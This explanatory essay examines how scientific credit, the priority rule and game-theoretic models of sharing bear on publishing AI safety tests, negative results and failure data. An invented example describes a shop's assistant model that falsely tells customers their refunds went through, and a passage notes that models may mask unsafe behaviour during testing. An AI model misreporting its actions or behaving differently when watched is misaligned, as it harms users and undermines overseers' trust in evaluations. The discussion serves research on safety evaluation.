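# Credit and incentives for sharing AI safety research, negative results and failure data

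## How scientific credit works, and which safety work it undervalues

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Universities, non-profits and AI companies all do this work, and much of its value depends on whether they share their findings with one another. A test for dangerous behaviour protects more people when every developer can run it, and a team that learns a safety technique has failed can work on something else.

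Scientists work for credit, which is recognition from their peers through authorship, citations, prizes and reputation. They aren't paid each time a colleague uses a finding, but they can turn credit into jobs, funding and status. Discoveries bring credit more reliably than building tests, reporting that a method did not work, or disclosing that a system failed. Nearly all the theory behind this claim comes from the sociology and philosophy of science in general, and there is little direct evidence about AI safety.

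### What scientists exchange for credit

The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, inferred four norms from what scientists write, how they ordinarily behave and what makes them indignant. Universalism is the norm that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of the nationality, race or standing of the person who makes it. Disinterestedness, as Merton used the term, means that expert colleagues police one another's work so closely that honest conduct is in a scientist's own interest, whatever the motive. Organised scepticism obliges scientists to withhold judgement until they have examined a belief against evidence and logic. The communist norm, which Merton named for common ownership, is that findings belong to the whole community and that scientists must communicate them rather than keep them secret. Merton's example of a violator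 is Henry Cavendish, who was admired for his talent and modesty but thought selfish because he kept important discoveries to himself.

The communist norm gives discoverers very few property rights over their findings. Boyle's law carries Boyle's name, but neither he nor his heirs acquired any special right over its use. Merton later argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that scientists come to own a finding only by giving it away, since publication establishes whose it is. He and the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had found an early form of this exchange in the work of Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's *Transactions* in the 17th century. Oldenburg persuaded secretive scientists to disclose their results in return for an institutional guarantee that they would be credited with the new knowledge. A few scientists have an era named after them and some win a Nobel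 Prize, but the most common form of recognition is a citation. Income, promotion and access to equipment follow from such recognition.

Scientists seem to hold the communist norm. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) cites two empirical studies in which over 90 per cent of scientists recognised it, and adds that most consistently follow it, though perhaps fewer than 90 per cent. These findings are about science at large and may not apply to AI companies, whose staff generally need their employer's permission to publish.

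### The priority rule

Under the priority rule, scientists give credit for a result only to whoever publishes it first, however small the lead. Heesen quotes the French scientist François Arago, who held that days, hours or even minutes could decide a question of priority.

A researcher therefore has every reason to publish a finished result at once, but a reason to keep a partial result quiet, because a rival could use it to finish first. The philosopher Michael Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, calls the rule a powerful disincentive for competing research programmes to share information. In a passage Heesen quotes, Strevens concludes that the interests of the scientist and of society coincide after a discovery and appear directly opposed before it. Heesen gives the example of Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes, who published the theoretical idea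 for the laser and then seem to have lost the race to build a working one, at least partly because their paper spurred on other teams. But Heesen disputes how often secrecy benefits scientists, based on a formal model in which they can claim credit for each intermediate step.

Strevens defended the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that it allocates research effort especially well where any success after the first brings society little additional benefit. A second, independent discovery of the structure of DNA, for example, would have taught biologists little new.

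Safety testing often doesn't meet that condition. If one team reports that a model behaves honestly, a second team that repeats the test or tries to break it adds substantial value, because the first team could be wrong and other people will rely on its result. Under the priority rule, the second team gets little credit. Scientists expect one another to do this checking, as organised scepticism requires, but they reserve most of the credit for originality.

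### One team, three kinds of output

An invented example helps distinguish the kinds of safety work. A team of safety researchers designs a test for deceptive behaviour in a language model that answers customers' questions for an online shop. They give the model tasks it cannot complete, such as issuing a refund while the payment system is down, and compare what it tells the customer with the log of what happened. The model gives a false report in 240 of 2,000 trials, or 12 per cent. The test is an evaluation method, a term that covers tests, benchmarks, datasets and procedures for measuring what an AI system does or whether it is safe.

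The team then tries to fix the problem by training the model further on examples of honest reports. It runs the test again and finds that the rate is still 12 per cent. This is a negative result, meaning a sound study whose outcome does not support the expected effect or improvement. If the team had run only 20 trials, or had tested the wrong copy of the model by mistake, the result would instead have been invalid and would have supported no conclusion about the fix.

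Some weeks later, the model tells a real customer that her refund has gone through when it has not, and she misses a rent payment. The record of that conversation is failure data, meaning records of a system behaving unsafely in testing or in use. Failure data also includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. If a clerk had noticed the false message and called the customer in time, other developers would learn about as much from the record. The transcripts of the 240 false reports are also failure data, and a team can withhold them even if it publishes its test.

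If the team publishes the test, every developer with a similar model can use it, and so can a regulator who wants to compare models. The team has to do extra work to turn a private script into something that strangers can run. It may well get credit for this, since people who report a score usually cite the test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), a preprint, gives ImageNet and GLUE as examples of the shared benchmarks that mainstream AI researchers have organised their field around. However, those benchmarks test image recognition and language skills, and their success does not show that a test for deception would bring as much credit.

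A method can also lose credit to the results it made possible. Merton describes a case from genetics in which R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two joint papers back to back, one describing a method and the other reporting what it showed in natural populations. Other scientists cited the method paper about 310 times and the results paper about 525 times. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to fame, since Lewontin was much better known among the population geneticists who read the papers and was senior author of the results paper. One pair of papers is not enough to distinguish that explanation from a preference for results over methods. Merton also notes that some methods become so familiar that people use them without naming the source, though he adds that knowledgeable peers can usually supply the missing reference.

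Reporting the failed fix mainly helps other teams that were about to try the same training. The researchers who ran the study have to spend time writing it up, and publishing gives their rivals knowledge that took work to obtain. They can expect little credit, since few people race to be the first to show that something does not work. According to Navaie, mainstream AI research culture nominally welcomes negative results but rewards them weakly. Across science, this contributes to publication bias, the over-representation of positive results in the published record.

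Navaie's own figures on reporting in AI safety are suggestive at best. The preprint scores eight influential papers in alignment, the part of AI safety that aims to keep the objectives and behaviour of capable systems compatible with human values. All eight scored zero on a criterion that combines full reporting of failures, disclosure of funding and a working channel for corrections. But Navaie picked the papers by hand, a single author did most of the scoring, and a zero on a combined criterion does not show how the papers did on each part.

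Publishing the refund case would benefit other shops that use the model, their customers, and developers of similar systems. The shop and the model's developer would lose business and might face a legal claim. The customer also has a stake, because the conversation is hers. Publishing would earn hardly any credit to offset these losses, because a conversation log is not the kind of discovery that the priority rule presupposes. The employee who discloses the log may get more blame than thanks.

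### Why a missing failure can mislead more than a missing success

A researcher can show that a system is able to do something with one convincing demonstration. If a model proves a hard theorem, fifty unreported failed attempts do not invalidate the proof, although they would lower anyone's estimate of the model's reliability. But a single counterexample disproves a claim that a system will not do something, so leaving that counterexample unpublished lets a false claim stand. Navaie counts this as one of two independent differences between mainstream AI research, which tries to show that a capability is present, and alignment research, which has to show that a hazard is absent. The other is that mainstream research aims for good average performance, while alignment research aims to limit the worst case. On this view, the 0.1 per cent of benchmark cases that a system fails are more informative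 than its score of 99.9 per cent.

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when nobody cheats and each published study is sound by itself. Suppose a model deceives users in one conversation out of 200, and twenty teams each test it on 200 conversations. By chance, about seven teams will see no deception. If all twenty publish, readers have 4,000 conversations with around 20 deceptions, and can estimate the rate fairly well. If only those seven publish, readers have 1,400 conversations without a single deception. Using the usual statistical method, they would conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.2 per cent, when the true figure is 0.5 per cent.

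Selective publication can also make the published record overstate the danger, because which results go unpublished depends on who decides what to publish. An outside academic can publish a paper about a striking case of deception, but may not be able to publish one about a test that found nothing.

Navaie argues that two further features of AI make the problem worse. First, a model may mask unsafe behaviour during testing, so even an honest clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers of aircraft or reactors largely do not face this problem. Second, outside checks that might expose an unreported failure seem to be rare. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share could be as high as 28 per cent, and one person did all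 the coding. The scores for the other eight papers are also higher than the preprint's text suggests. The text describes independent verification as near zero in every group, but the table gives an average of partial credit or close to it in three of the four subfields.

### The researcher, the group and the company

Heesen's model treats a whole team as one scientist. This simplification is reasonable for a race between university laboratories, but it leaves out a lot in AI safety, where the person who finds something, her group and the company that owns the AI model can want different things.

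An individual researcher wants credit that stays with her when she changes employers, as a published test does. If she spends three months documenting a failed fix, she can't spend that time looking for one that works, and she will have to explain the gap in her list of papers herself.

A research group has to win grants and attract recruits, so it may want to hold back a good test until its members have written their own follow-up papers. If it studies a commercial model, it also needs continued access to that model, and it may hesitate to publish results that would embarrass the company providing it, even when one of its members would gladly publish them.

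A company depends on revenue, and scientific recognition matters to it only so far as it helps with recruitment, trust or sales. Merton wrote in 1942 that the communist norm was incompatible with treating technology as private property. He cited an 1897 American court decision, which held that someone who makes an invention "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". A developer might be happy to publish the deception test, particularly if its own model does well on it. It has less reason to disclose the refund case, because a company that discloses alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors. Credit cannot decide whether the case is disclosed, because the researcher who might earn it does not own the log.

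### One party pays and many gain

Safety information is what economists call a public good. One person's use of it leaves just as much for others, and once it is public, its producer cannot easily keep anyone from benefiting. Merton contrasts scientific knowledge with the shared resources in the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", which people ruin by overuse. Heavy use does not damage knowledge and tends to add to it, so the difficulty is getting someone to supply it.

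In the invented case, suppose the team took two months to try the fix, five other teams are planning to try it, and a proper write-up takes two weeks. Publishing would save the other teams ten months of work in total. The write-up is clearly worthwhile for the six teams as a group, but it leaves the team that writes it worse off unless the others give something in return.

In ordinary science, researchers credit the work they use by citing it. But a team that drops its plan after reading about someone else's failure usually writes no paper in which to cite it. Similarly, a developer that reads about the refund case and fixes its own model in time has no incident to report, so the shop that disclosed the problem may never learn that it helped.

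## When the pursuit of credit leads researchers to share

A team that has finished part of a project can publish that part now or keep it as a head start on the rest. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of this choice, and they disagree about what a researcher who wants credit should do. Strevens argues in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* that such a researcher has good reason to withhold partial results unless everyone agrees to share. Heesen argues that the researcher should usually publish even without such an agreement, provided that colleagues give enough credit for partial results. The answer matters to safety researchers because many of their results are partial and bring little credit.

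### An agreement that every team would sign

Strevens describes sharing before a discovery as a prisoner's dilemma. Each team gains by withholding its unfinished work, because sharing it helps its rivals more than it helps the team, yet all the teams do better if everyone shares than if nobody does. Strevens concludes that self-interested scientists would sign a contract to share everything, and he uses this to justify the communist norm.

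For the argument to work, even a team that is ahead must expect to gain by signing. Strevens therefore looks at what sharing does to a team's race-clinching probability. Suppose that teams F and G want to make the same discovery, and that either might never get there. F's race-clinching probability is its chance of finishing first in the cases where both teams would eventually finish:

P(F finishes before G) / P(both would finish)

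The top line counts only cases in which both would finish, since F has nobody to beat if G would never get there.

Strevens considers three effects that sharing could have on two competing teams, F and G. It could raise each team's chance of ever succeeding, bring both teams' discoveries forward by the same amount of time, or speed both teams up by the same factor. None of these changes how often F beats G when both would finish, so the race-clinching probability stays the same. That probability does change if sharing speeds up one team more than the other.

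An invented example shows how both teams can gain from sharing. Suppose F has a 60 per cent chance of eventually succeeding and G, independently, has a 50 per cent chance, and when both would succeed, F gets there first 60 per cent of the time. F then wins 48 per cent of the time, G wins 32 per cent of the time, and neither succeeds in the remaining 20 per cent. If sharing raises their chances of success to 80 and 70 per cent, F wins about 58 per cent of the time and G about 36 per cent. The extra wins come from cases in which both teams would otherwise have failed.

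But a constant race-clinching probability does not guarantee that everyone gains. Suppose F starts with a 90 per cent chance of success and G with only 20 per cent, and sharing raises these to 95 and 90 per cent. F's chance of getting the credit falls from about 83 to 61 per cent, because G is now a serious rival. A team in F's position might prefer a contract under which it gives only as much as it receives. Strevens thinks complicated contracts like this are less likely than a simple rule to share everything, because of the effort the teams would need to agree on how to measure information.

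### Credit for each stage

Heesen disagrees with Strevens about whether scientists need the contract at all. He explains the disagreement with a distinction from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. If most people in a country drive on the right, a newcomer will want to do the same, even if nobody thinks she ought to. Sharing food is different, since many people might keep their food if nobody expected them to share it. In Strevens's account, scientists share their results as people share food, because others expect them to. Heesen thinks scientists would often share even without that expectation, because they can claim credit for each part of a project as they finish it.

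Schawlow and Townes may have lost the race to build a laser by publishing its design, but they also got a patent by moving early. Boyer (2013) recounts in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* that they applied for the patent in 1958, and that a scientist named Gould failed with a similar application in March 1959 because they had priority.

Boyer models two equally able scientists who work through a series of steps. In each period, each scientist has the same chance of completing her next step, and a scientist who publishes gives away her whole lead. In simple cases, even a selfish scientist should publish every step. When some steps are harder or better rewarded than others, she may do better to wait.

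Heesen extends this to any number of teams, working at different speeds. A project has k stages, which the teams must complete in order. The first team to publish stage j gets c_j units of credit for it. Team i works on stage j at speed λ_ij, and the time it needs is random. The probability that it takes longer than t is e^(−λ_ij t), so the average time is 1/λ_ij. This is known as an exponential distribution, and it has two convenient properties:

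- Time already spent on a stage does not make a team any more likely to finish it soon.
- The chance that a particular team is the next to finish its current stage is its speed divided by the sum of all the teams' speeds.

Heesen defends this choice by citing studies that found inventors and researchers produce patents and scientific papers at roughly the intervals this distribution predicts.

A team that completes a stage can publish it, which earns the credit for that stage and any earlier unpublished stages. Every other team can then start on the next stage. The team can instead say nothing and start on the next stage alone. Whoever completes the last stage always publishes.

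The key assumption, which Heesen calls proportional credit, is that for every team i and every stage j that comes before a stage j′:

c_j λ_ij ≥ c_j′ λ_ij′

Each side is the credit for a stage divided by the average time the team needs for it. The assumption is that a later stage never brings more credit per unit of time than an earlier one. If the second stage takes twice as long as the first, for example, it can bring at most twice the credit.

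In a companion report, *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (2017), Heesen proves that if this assumption holds, credit-seeking teams will publish each stage as soon as they finish it. If teams know when a rival has finished a stage, even one it keeps secret, reasoning backwards from the end of the game shows that publishing is the rational choice at every point. Every other equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no team can gain by departing on its own) leads to the same behaviour. If teams can't see each other's unpublished progress, publishing immediately is the only equilibrium, and a team that departs from it expects strictly less credit.

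Heesen does not claim that real scientists calculate like this. His third theorem covers scientists who usually repeat what they did last time, occasionally try something else, and keep the change if it earned them more credit. If they try something else rarely enough, they will eventually all share nearly all of the time. This explanation requires that scientists cared about credit before they had a norm of sharing, and the history is at least consistent with that. In 1610, Galileo announced an observation of Saturn as an anagram, which established his priority without revealing to his rivals what he had seen. The norm of open communication dates from around 1665, when the first scientific journals appeared.

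Two of Heesen's numerical examples show how much the decision to publish depends on the credit for each stage. Both have two teams and two stages worth 16 units of credit each, and neither team can see the other's unpublished work. In the first example, one team works three times as fast as the other. The faster team expects 24 units if both publish and 23.25 if it alone holds back, so it should publish. In the second, the teams are equally fast, but the second stage takes a third as long as the first, which breaks the assumption of proportional credit. Each team expects 16 units if both publish and 17 if it alone holds back. Both therefore hold back and still expect 16 each, but everybody else has to wait longer for the result.

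### Two teams and two stages

Another invented example applies Heesen's game to safety work. Two equally fast teams each want to build a test for deception in language models (stage one) and then a training method that reduces deception (stage two). The stages are equally hard and earn c1 and c2 units of credit. One team finishes its test first and knows it is ahead.

If it publishes the test, it gets c1 for certain. Both teams then start level on the training method, so it has an even chance of getting c2 as well. Its expected credit is c1 + c2/2.

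If the leader holds back, it can work on the training method while its rival is still building a test. Half the time, the leader finishes the method first and collects c1 + c2. The other half of the time, the rival completes its own test first. If the rival then publishes at once, the leader loses c1 and has an even chance of c2, so holding back yields c1/2 + 3c2/4 on average. Publishing is at least as good if c1 ≥ c2/2, that is, if the test earns at least half as much credit as the training method.

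If the rival also keeps its test secret, the two teams have an even chance of taking all the credit once the rival catches up. Holding back is then worth 3(c1 + c2)/4 to the leader. Publishing is still worth c1 + c2/2, so the condition for publishing tightens to c1 ≥ c2.

| Credit for the test (c1), with c2 = 1 | Publish | Hold back, rival publishes | Hold back, rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
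| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.9 |

A rival that wanted only credit would publish once it caught up, because it would have no lead left to protect and could claim c1. The stricter condition therefore matters mainly when a rival has some other reason for secrecy, such as company policy. It also applies only if the leader knows that it is first. For a team that can't tell whether it is first or second, c1 ≥ c2/2 is enough to make publishing worthwhile, whatever its rival does, because it loses nothing by publishing if it is second.

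Secrecy also delays the result. If each stage takes one team a year on average, two teams that publish their tests will have a training method after an average of one year, compared with 15 months if they keep the tests secret.

Whether the leader publishes a test depends on how the credit for it compares with the credit for what comes next. If a field gives more credit for breakthroughs but no more for tests, teams become more likely to hold back their tests. A funder who wants teams to publish tests early could reward the tests more, or give less extra credit to whoever finishes the project.

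Credit is less likely to lead researchers to share negative results and failure data, since both earn so little of it. Negative results also fit poorly into the game, where every completed stage takes a team closer to the goal and nobody reaches a dead end. Disclosing failure data can harm its owner, which amounts to negative credit. In that case the owner would lose by publishing even without rivals, so Heesen's result gives no reason to expect disclosure.

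### Objections to Heesen's explanation

In practice, credit may often not be proportional to difficulty. Heesen acknowledges that scientists tend to reward a contribution for its value to society instead, and that whoever completes the final stage may get a relatively large share. He suggests that these could be the cases in which scientists keep partial results to themselves. This is hard to test because nobody has an independent measure of how difficult a stage was or how much credit it brings. The theorems show what would follow if credit were proportional, but how often it is remains an open question.

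Strevens objects that the scientists in Heesen's account share only what a journal would publish, and only once it is ready, so raw data and the details of experimental methods would stay hidden. Heesen replies that scientists do share much less when material is too small or too detailed to publish, so there may be no norm of sharing it to explain. He recommends that a community that wants such material give credit for it. This reply may be adequate as an account of existing science, but it is a large concession for AI safety, because transcripts, test code and records of failed runs are the kind of material that Strevens says would stay hidden.

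Another objection is that scientists disapprove of colleagues who keep secrets, whereas Heesen's game implies that rivals should be pleased. Total credit in the game is fixed, so rivals benefit when a team makes the mistake of holding back. Heesen answers that the disapproval comes from researchers outside the race, who have to wait longer for a result they could use. Seeing who complains most about a secretive team could therefore help decide between the two explanations. It should be direct competitors if sharing depends on a contract, and people working on neighbouring problems if Heesen is right.

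The total is fixed partly because someone always completes the project in Heesen's game. In Strevens's model everyone might fail, and sharing makes that less likely. Heesen grants that allowing for failure is more realistic, but he leaves open whether teams would still publish in a model with both a risk of failure and credit for partial results. Leaving out the risk of failure matters for safety research because nobody knows whether some of its problems can be solved.

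### Stronger teams, alliances and the choice to take part

The strongest team usually has the most to gain from secrecy, because it is the most likely to turn a head start into a win. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, calculate how much credit is enough to prevent secrecy. They study essentially the same game as Heesen, and their simplest result assumes that a team's advantage over its rivals is the same at every stage. Sharing is then an equilibrium if each stage earns at least a fraction α of the credit for any later stage, after adjusting for difficulty, where α is the strongest team's share of the total ability in the race. With two equal teams, α is one half, which matches the threshold in the example above. With ten equal teams, it is one tenth. If one team has 80 per cent of the ability, it is 0.8.

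Teams can also form alliances, sharing results within the group and keeping them from everyone else. Preventing this takes more credit, because an alliance is stronger than any of its members. Banerjee and colleagues replace α with the combined share of every team except the weakest. For five equal teams, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

A group of teams can encourage sharing by committing to it before the race begins. If their combined ability at least matches that of any single team, and credit is proportional to difficulty, sharing becomes the only equilibrium. The researchers compare this with the Polymath project, in which mathematicians work on open problems in public. A core group committed to open discussion, and others then joined.

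They also describe the case where only the last stage earns credit. Every team then does best by holding back, whatever the others do. This can greatly delay a project when there are many teams. For example, suppose 20 equal teams face a project with 40 stages, and one team working alone needs a month per stage on average. If they all publish each stage, they will finish in about two months. If they all work in secret, even the luckiest team will probably need more than two years.

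However, sharing does not always lead to the fastest result. Different teams may be good at different parts of a project, and credit can draw them all to the same part. In an example from Heesen, with one unit of time taken as a year, two tasks can be done in either order. One scientist needs an average of six months for the first task and a year for the second, while the other needs a year for the first and six months for the second. If each starts with the task she is better at, and they share their results, they will finish both in an average of seven months. But if the first task brings more than twice the credit of the second, both will start on it, and the project will take an average of eight months.

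A more basic problem is that researchers can decide not to take part, whereas the models above keep every team in the race to the end. The model in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) lets scientists choose whether to set aside their usual work and enter. In one example, three scholars hope to decode an ancient sequence of symbols, and each must give up 4 units to enter. If the two stronger scholars are already working on it, the third can expect a return of only about 3.2 units, so she stays out.

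Publishing partial results can delay the complete solution if it leads the scientists most able to finish to drop out. A scientist might stay to the end if only the complete solution earned credit, but leave once others have published the easy stages. Bergstrom and colleagues show that this can happen, though not how often. In AI safety, it would be a concern if researchers published many easy tests and left the harder problems alone because the remaining credit did not justify the effort.

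### Sharing with a colleague who asks

So far, a team's only options have been to tell everyone or tell nobody. A scientist may also get a private request for data or materials, and her answer can affect how the other person treats her later. Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues (2009), in *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists*, model this as a prisoner's dilemma between two scientists competing for a prize. If they meet only once, neither shares. If they expect to meet again, each can share for as long as the other does, and stop for good after a refusal. Sharing can then last if, for both scientists:

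gain from refusing once / value per round of the other's materials ≤ expected number of further rounds

For example, if refusing to share gains a scientist 6 units and access to her colleague's materials is worth 2 units per round, she must expect at least three more rounds for sharing to be worthwhile. In the model, scientists share more when the prize is small, the relationship is likely to last and the rivals are evenly matched.

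A second model describes a scientist who presents unfinished work at a conference. She hopes for credit, but whoever solves the problem may use her idea without mentioning it. Let W be the prize, σ the fraction of the problem she has solved, and R the reputation that the winner would lose if caught. The winner does better by acknowledging her if the chance of being caught is greater than σW/(R + W). If she has solved 40 per cent of the problem and R is as large as the prize, that chance must exceed 20 per cent. With only two scientists in the field, nobody else can notice the omission, so the winner never acknowledges her. She will then present her work only if the feedback is valuable enough.

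Haeussler and colleagues compared these predictions with a survey of 1,173 bio-scientists in Germany and the United Kingdom. Respondents who saw tougher competition in their field were less willing to share in either setting. Scientists below the rank of professor, who generally lacked tenure, were less willing to grant private requests. This fits the prediction about short relationships, although a single discovery may also be worth more to someone who still needs a permanent job. Age had no clear effect, but few respondents were close to retirement.

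Respondents who thought open exchange was normal in their field were more willing to share, both privately and publicly. This seems to favour Strevens slightly, since it suggests that scientists share when they expect others to share too. But people who like to share may assume that their colleagues do as well. The survey also measured what scientists said they were willing to do rather than what they did, and it covered biology in public institutions. It provides little direct evidence about AI companies, except that respondents who thought patents mattered for their reputation were less willing to share, both privately and publicly.

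### An agreement to share only safety results

AI developers could make a narrower agreement than the one Strevens describes, sharing safety results with one another but keeping private anything that made their systems more capable. Supporters argue that most of the reward for building a very powerful AI system comes at the last stage, when a company can deploy it and earn money. If so, proportional credit fails, and self-interest alone won't lead developers to share results. Supporters also argue that safety results probably don't change who finishes first, so signing wouldn't hurt a developer's chances in the race, and any developer with some concern for safety would gain. Since capability research would stay secret, the agreement would also avoid speeding up the arrival of dangerous systems.

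The claim about the last stage is plausible if one final insight produces a large jump in ability. It is less clear if progress is gradual, because AI companies already earn money from each generation of models. In either case, Heesen's result does not apply to AI companies. The teams he describes get nothing for a stage until they publish it, but a company can sell access to a model without explaining how it works, so it can collect the reward for an early stage and keep its head start.

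The claim that safety results leave the race unchanged is harder to defend. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model a better product. Even a test that adds nothing to a model's abilities can affect the race if developers have to run it before release. Suppose one company has already built such a test and will be ready to release its model in ten months. Its rival needs twelve months, including four to build its own version of the test. If the leader shares its test, the rival will be ready in eight months and will win. Sharing saves the rival four months and the leader none, and Strevens's result no longer holds when the effect is unequal in this way.

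The claim is most plausible for a test that rivals would not have built themselves and do not need before release. But it's unclear what a contract would add for such results. If sharing has no drawbacks, a developer that cares at all about safety has a reason to publish without an agreement. If sharing takes staff time, creates legal risk or gives up an advantage, developers face the prisoner's dilemma again, and those that would lose most have a reason not to sign. Strevens's scientists accept such drawbacks because sharing makes the discovery more likely. Leading AI developers may each think they will succeed eventually anyway, in which case sharing does not improve their chance of winning. The remaining benefit is safer systems, which help the public and every developer, including those that contribute nothing.

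It might help if companies could agree to share before they knew which of them was ahead. But people who run AI companies probably tend to think their chances are better than average, and a company that thinks it is winning will expect to give more than it gets.

The signatories would also have to decide what counts as a safety result. Strevens preferred a contract to share everything because narrower ones are hard to administer, and the boundary of this one is particularly easy to dispute. A developer could withhold a useful training method by calling it capability research, and the others might not find out, since they can't see what it has discovered. Companies could publicly promise to share, so that breaking the promise would damage their reputation, but this works only if somebody can detect the breach.

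Repeated dealings could give developers another reason to comply, as they do for scientists who exchange materials. The few leading AI developers could each stop sharing with a company that broke its word. But the same model predicts less sharing when the prize is large and the relationship may soon end. A developer that expected to win a decisive lead within a year would have little reason to fear losing access to its rivals' safety results afterwards.

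## Authorship and the division of credit within a project

The models of sharing treat each team as a single scientist, but a team has to divide its credit among its members. An engineer who builds a deception test and sees a colleague get the credit has little reason to build another, even if the team does well.

Scientists recognise contributions in several ways. Authors claim credit for a paper and accept responsibility for it. A contribution statement, usually at the end of a paper, lists who did what. An acknowledgement thanks people who helped but don't qualify as authors. A data citation lists a dataset in the references as a work in its own right, so its creators get credit when others reuse it.

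### Who counts as an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes widely used criteria. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four conditions:

- She made a substantial contribution to designing the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
- She drafted the paper or reviewed it critically.
- She approved the final version.
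- She agrees to be accountable for the whole of the work, including helping to resolve any doubts about its accuracy.

Under the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, raising money, supervising a group in a general way or editing the language is not enough to qualify someone as an author. The committee also says that if a colleague contributed substantially to the study's design, data or analysis, authors should not exclude her by denying her the chance to review the draft. It rules out chatbots as authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work.

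Many papers seem to break such rules. Maddi and Teixeira da Silva (2024), in *Beyond Authorship*, examined the roles that authors declared in 81,823 articles in the general science journal *PLOS ONE*. They treated funding, administration, supervision and supplying resources as insufficient for authorship. In 9.14 per cent of the articles, at least one author had declared only these roles. The true share may be higher, because Maddi and Teixeira da Silva assumed that every author had approved the paper and accepted responsibility for it. They also cite a survey of more than 8,000 researchers, nearly half of whom had encountered a disagreement over who should be named as an author.

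### The order of names

Readers often infer who did the work from the order of names on a paper, but conventions differ between fields. In computer science, the first author is usually the main contributor and the last is the senior supervisor. Economists typically list authors alphabetically.

Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, compared these conventions with evidence of who wrote what. They collected the source files of 1.6 million papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and looked for macros, the shorthand commands that authors define for themselves. If an author had used a macro in an earlier paper, they counted her as a likely contributor to any later joint paper that contained it. In computer science, contributions declined down the author list, while in economics they were fairly even. Across fields, first authors worked more on methods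 and experiments, and last authors on introductions and discussions. The method measures writing, particularly of equations, so it would miss someone who tested a model or labelled its answers but wrote nothing.

### How a field might stop ordering names by contribution

In *The evolution of scientific credit* (*Royal Society Open Science*, 2026), Handfield and Zollman model how a field could come to adopt an author order that ignores contribution. A junior and a senior researcher are considering a joint project. Each proposes either that whoever contributes more should go first or that the junior should always go first. If the senior proposes putting the junior first and the junior proposes going by contribution, they toss a coin. They fail to agree, and publish separately, only if the junior proposes going first and the senior proposes going by contribution.

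The two parts are worth 1 in total if published separately, and a joint paper is worth 1 + ĉ, where ĉ is the gain from collaborating. Other scientists divide the credit using the order of names, what they expected of each author and the rule they think is in force. They sometimes mistakenly give all the credit to one person, the first author with probability ε and the senior researcher with probability χ. The conflict between the two researchers comes from the bias towards first authors, since each wants the better chance of being first.

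Handfield and Zollman then assume that a strategy spreads when it earns more credit than the alternative. Both rules are stable, and which one a field adopts depends partly on who loses more when a collaboration fails. For example, suppose ĉ is 0.2 and everyone expects the senior to do 70 per cent of the work. Leaving the biases aside, if they fail to agree, the senior loses 0.14 and the junior loses 0.06. Seniors therefore learn faster than juniors to give way. Once most seniors have given way, juniors can insist on going first at little risk, and the field settles on putting the senior last. Game theorists call this the Red King effect, in which the side that adapts more slowly gets the better deal.

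It is unclear whether senior researchers have more at stake than junior ones. Senior researchers tend to run more collaborations at once, but junior researchers have less secure jobs. Handfield and Zollman leave the question open. Their main evidence is that laboratory sciences, where senior researchers oversee many projects, often list the senior author last. They doubt that the mechanism explains alphabetical order, because a researcher named Zhang has no more to lose than one named Ahmed.

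### When collaborators would rather publish alone

Their second model takes the rule as given. The two researchers now know exactly how much each has contributed, and they publish together only if neither would get more credit alone. If the order ignores contribution, readers give each author the share they expected beforehand. Let μ be the share they expected from the junior and c the share she actually contributed. The junior refuses to publish jointly if

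c > μ(1 + ĉ)

and the senior refuses if

1 − c > (1 − μ)(1 + ĉ).

A simple case shows why ordering authors by contribution works better. Suppose a project has two authors, every division of the work between them is equally likely, ĉ is 0.2, and readers make no mistakes. If the order of names carries no information, each author gets 0.6 units of credit, so an author who did more than 60 per cent of the work would rather publish alone. The two publish together only when each did between 40 and 60 per cent, which happens in a fifth of projects.

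If the main contributor is listed first, readers know who did more but not how much more. On average the larger share is 75 per cent, so the first author gets 0.9 units of credit and the second gets 0.3. The two publish together when the larger share is between 70 and 90 per cent, which happens in two fifths of projects. Above 90 per cent, the main contributor resents the second author's credit. Below 70 per cent, the second author resents being treated as a minor contributor. The paper's results show that this second kind of resentment arises under norms that reflect contribution, although its abstract attributes it to norms that ignore contribution.

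Handfield and Zollman find that ordering authors by contribution generally leads to fewer failures. The exceptions are mostly projects of moderate to high value where everyone expects contributions to be very unequal. They present the work as very preliminary. They consider only two authors and two ordering rules, leave out contribution statements, and assume that readers immediately notice when a norm changes. They also point out that larger teams find it harder to agree on who did more, which could favour an order that ignores contribution.

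Collaborations probably break down less often than the model predicts. In the simple case above, most projects fail under either rule, whereas real collaborators seldom split a finished paper in two, which may be because they can't separate their contributions or want to work together again. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, and the result applies best where each person has something she could publish alone.

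### The CRediT roles and safety work

The Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT, is a list of 14 roles for contribution statements. The roles are conceptualisation, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualisation, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing. The taxonomy became an American national standard in 2022, according to NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (Solen, Willett and McNutt, 2026) cites an estimate that 22.5 per cent of the 2024 publications with full text in a large database used these roles.

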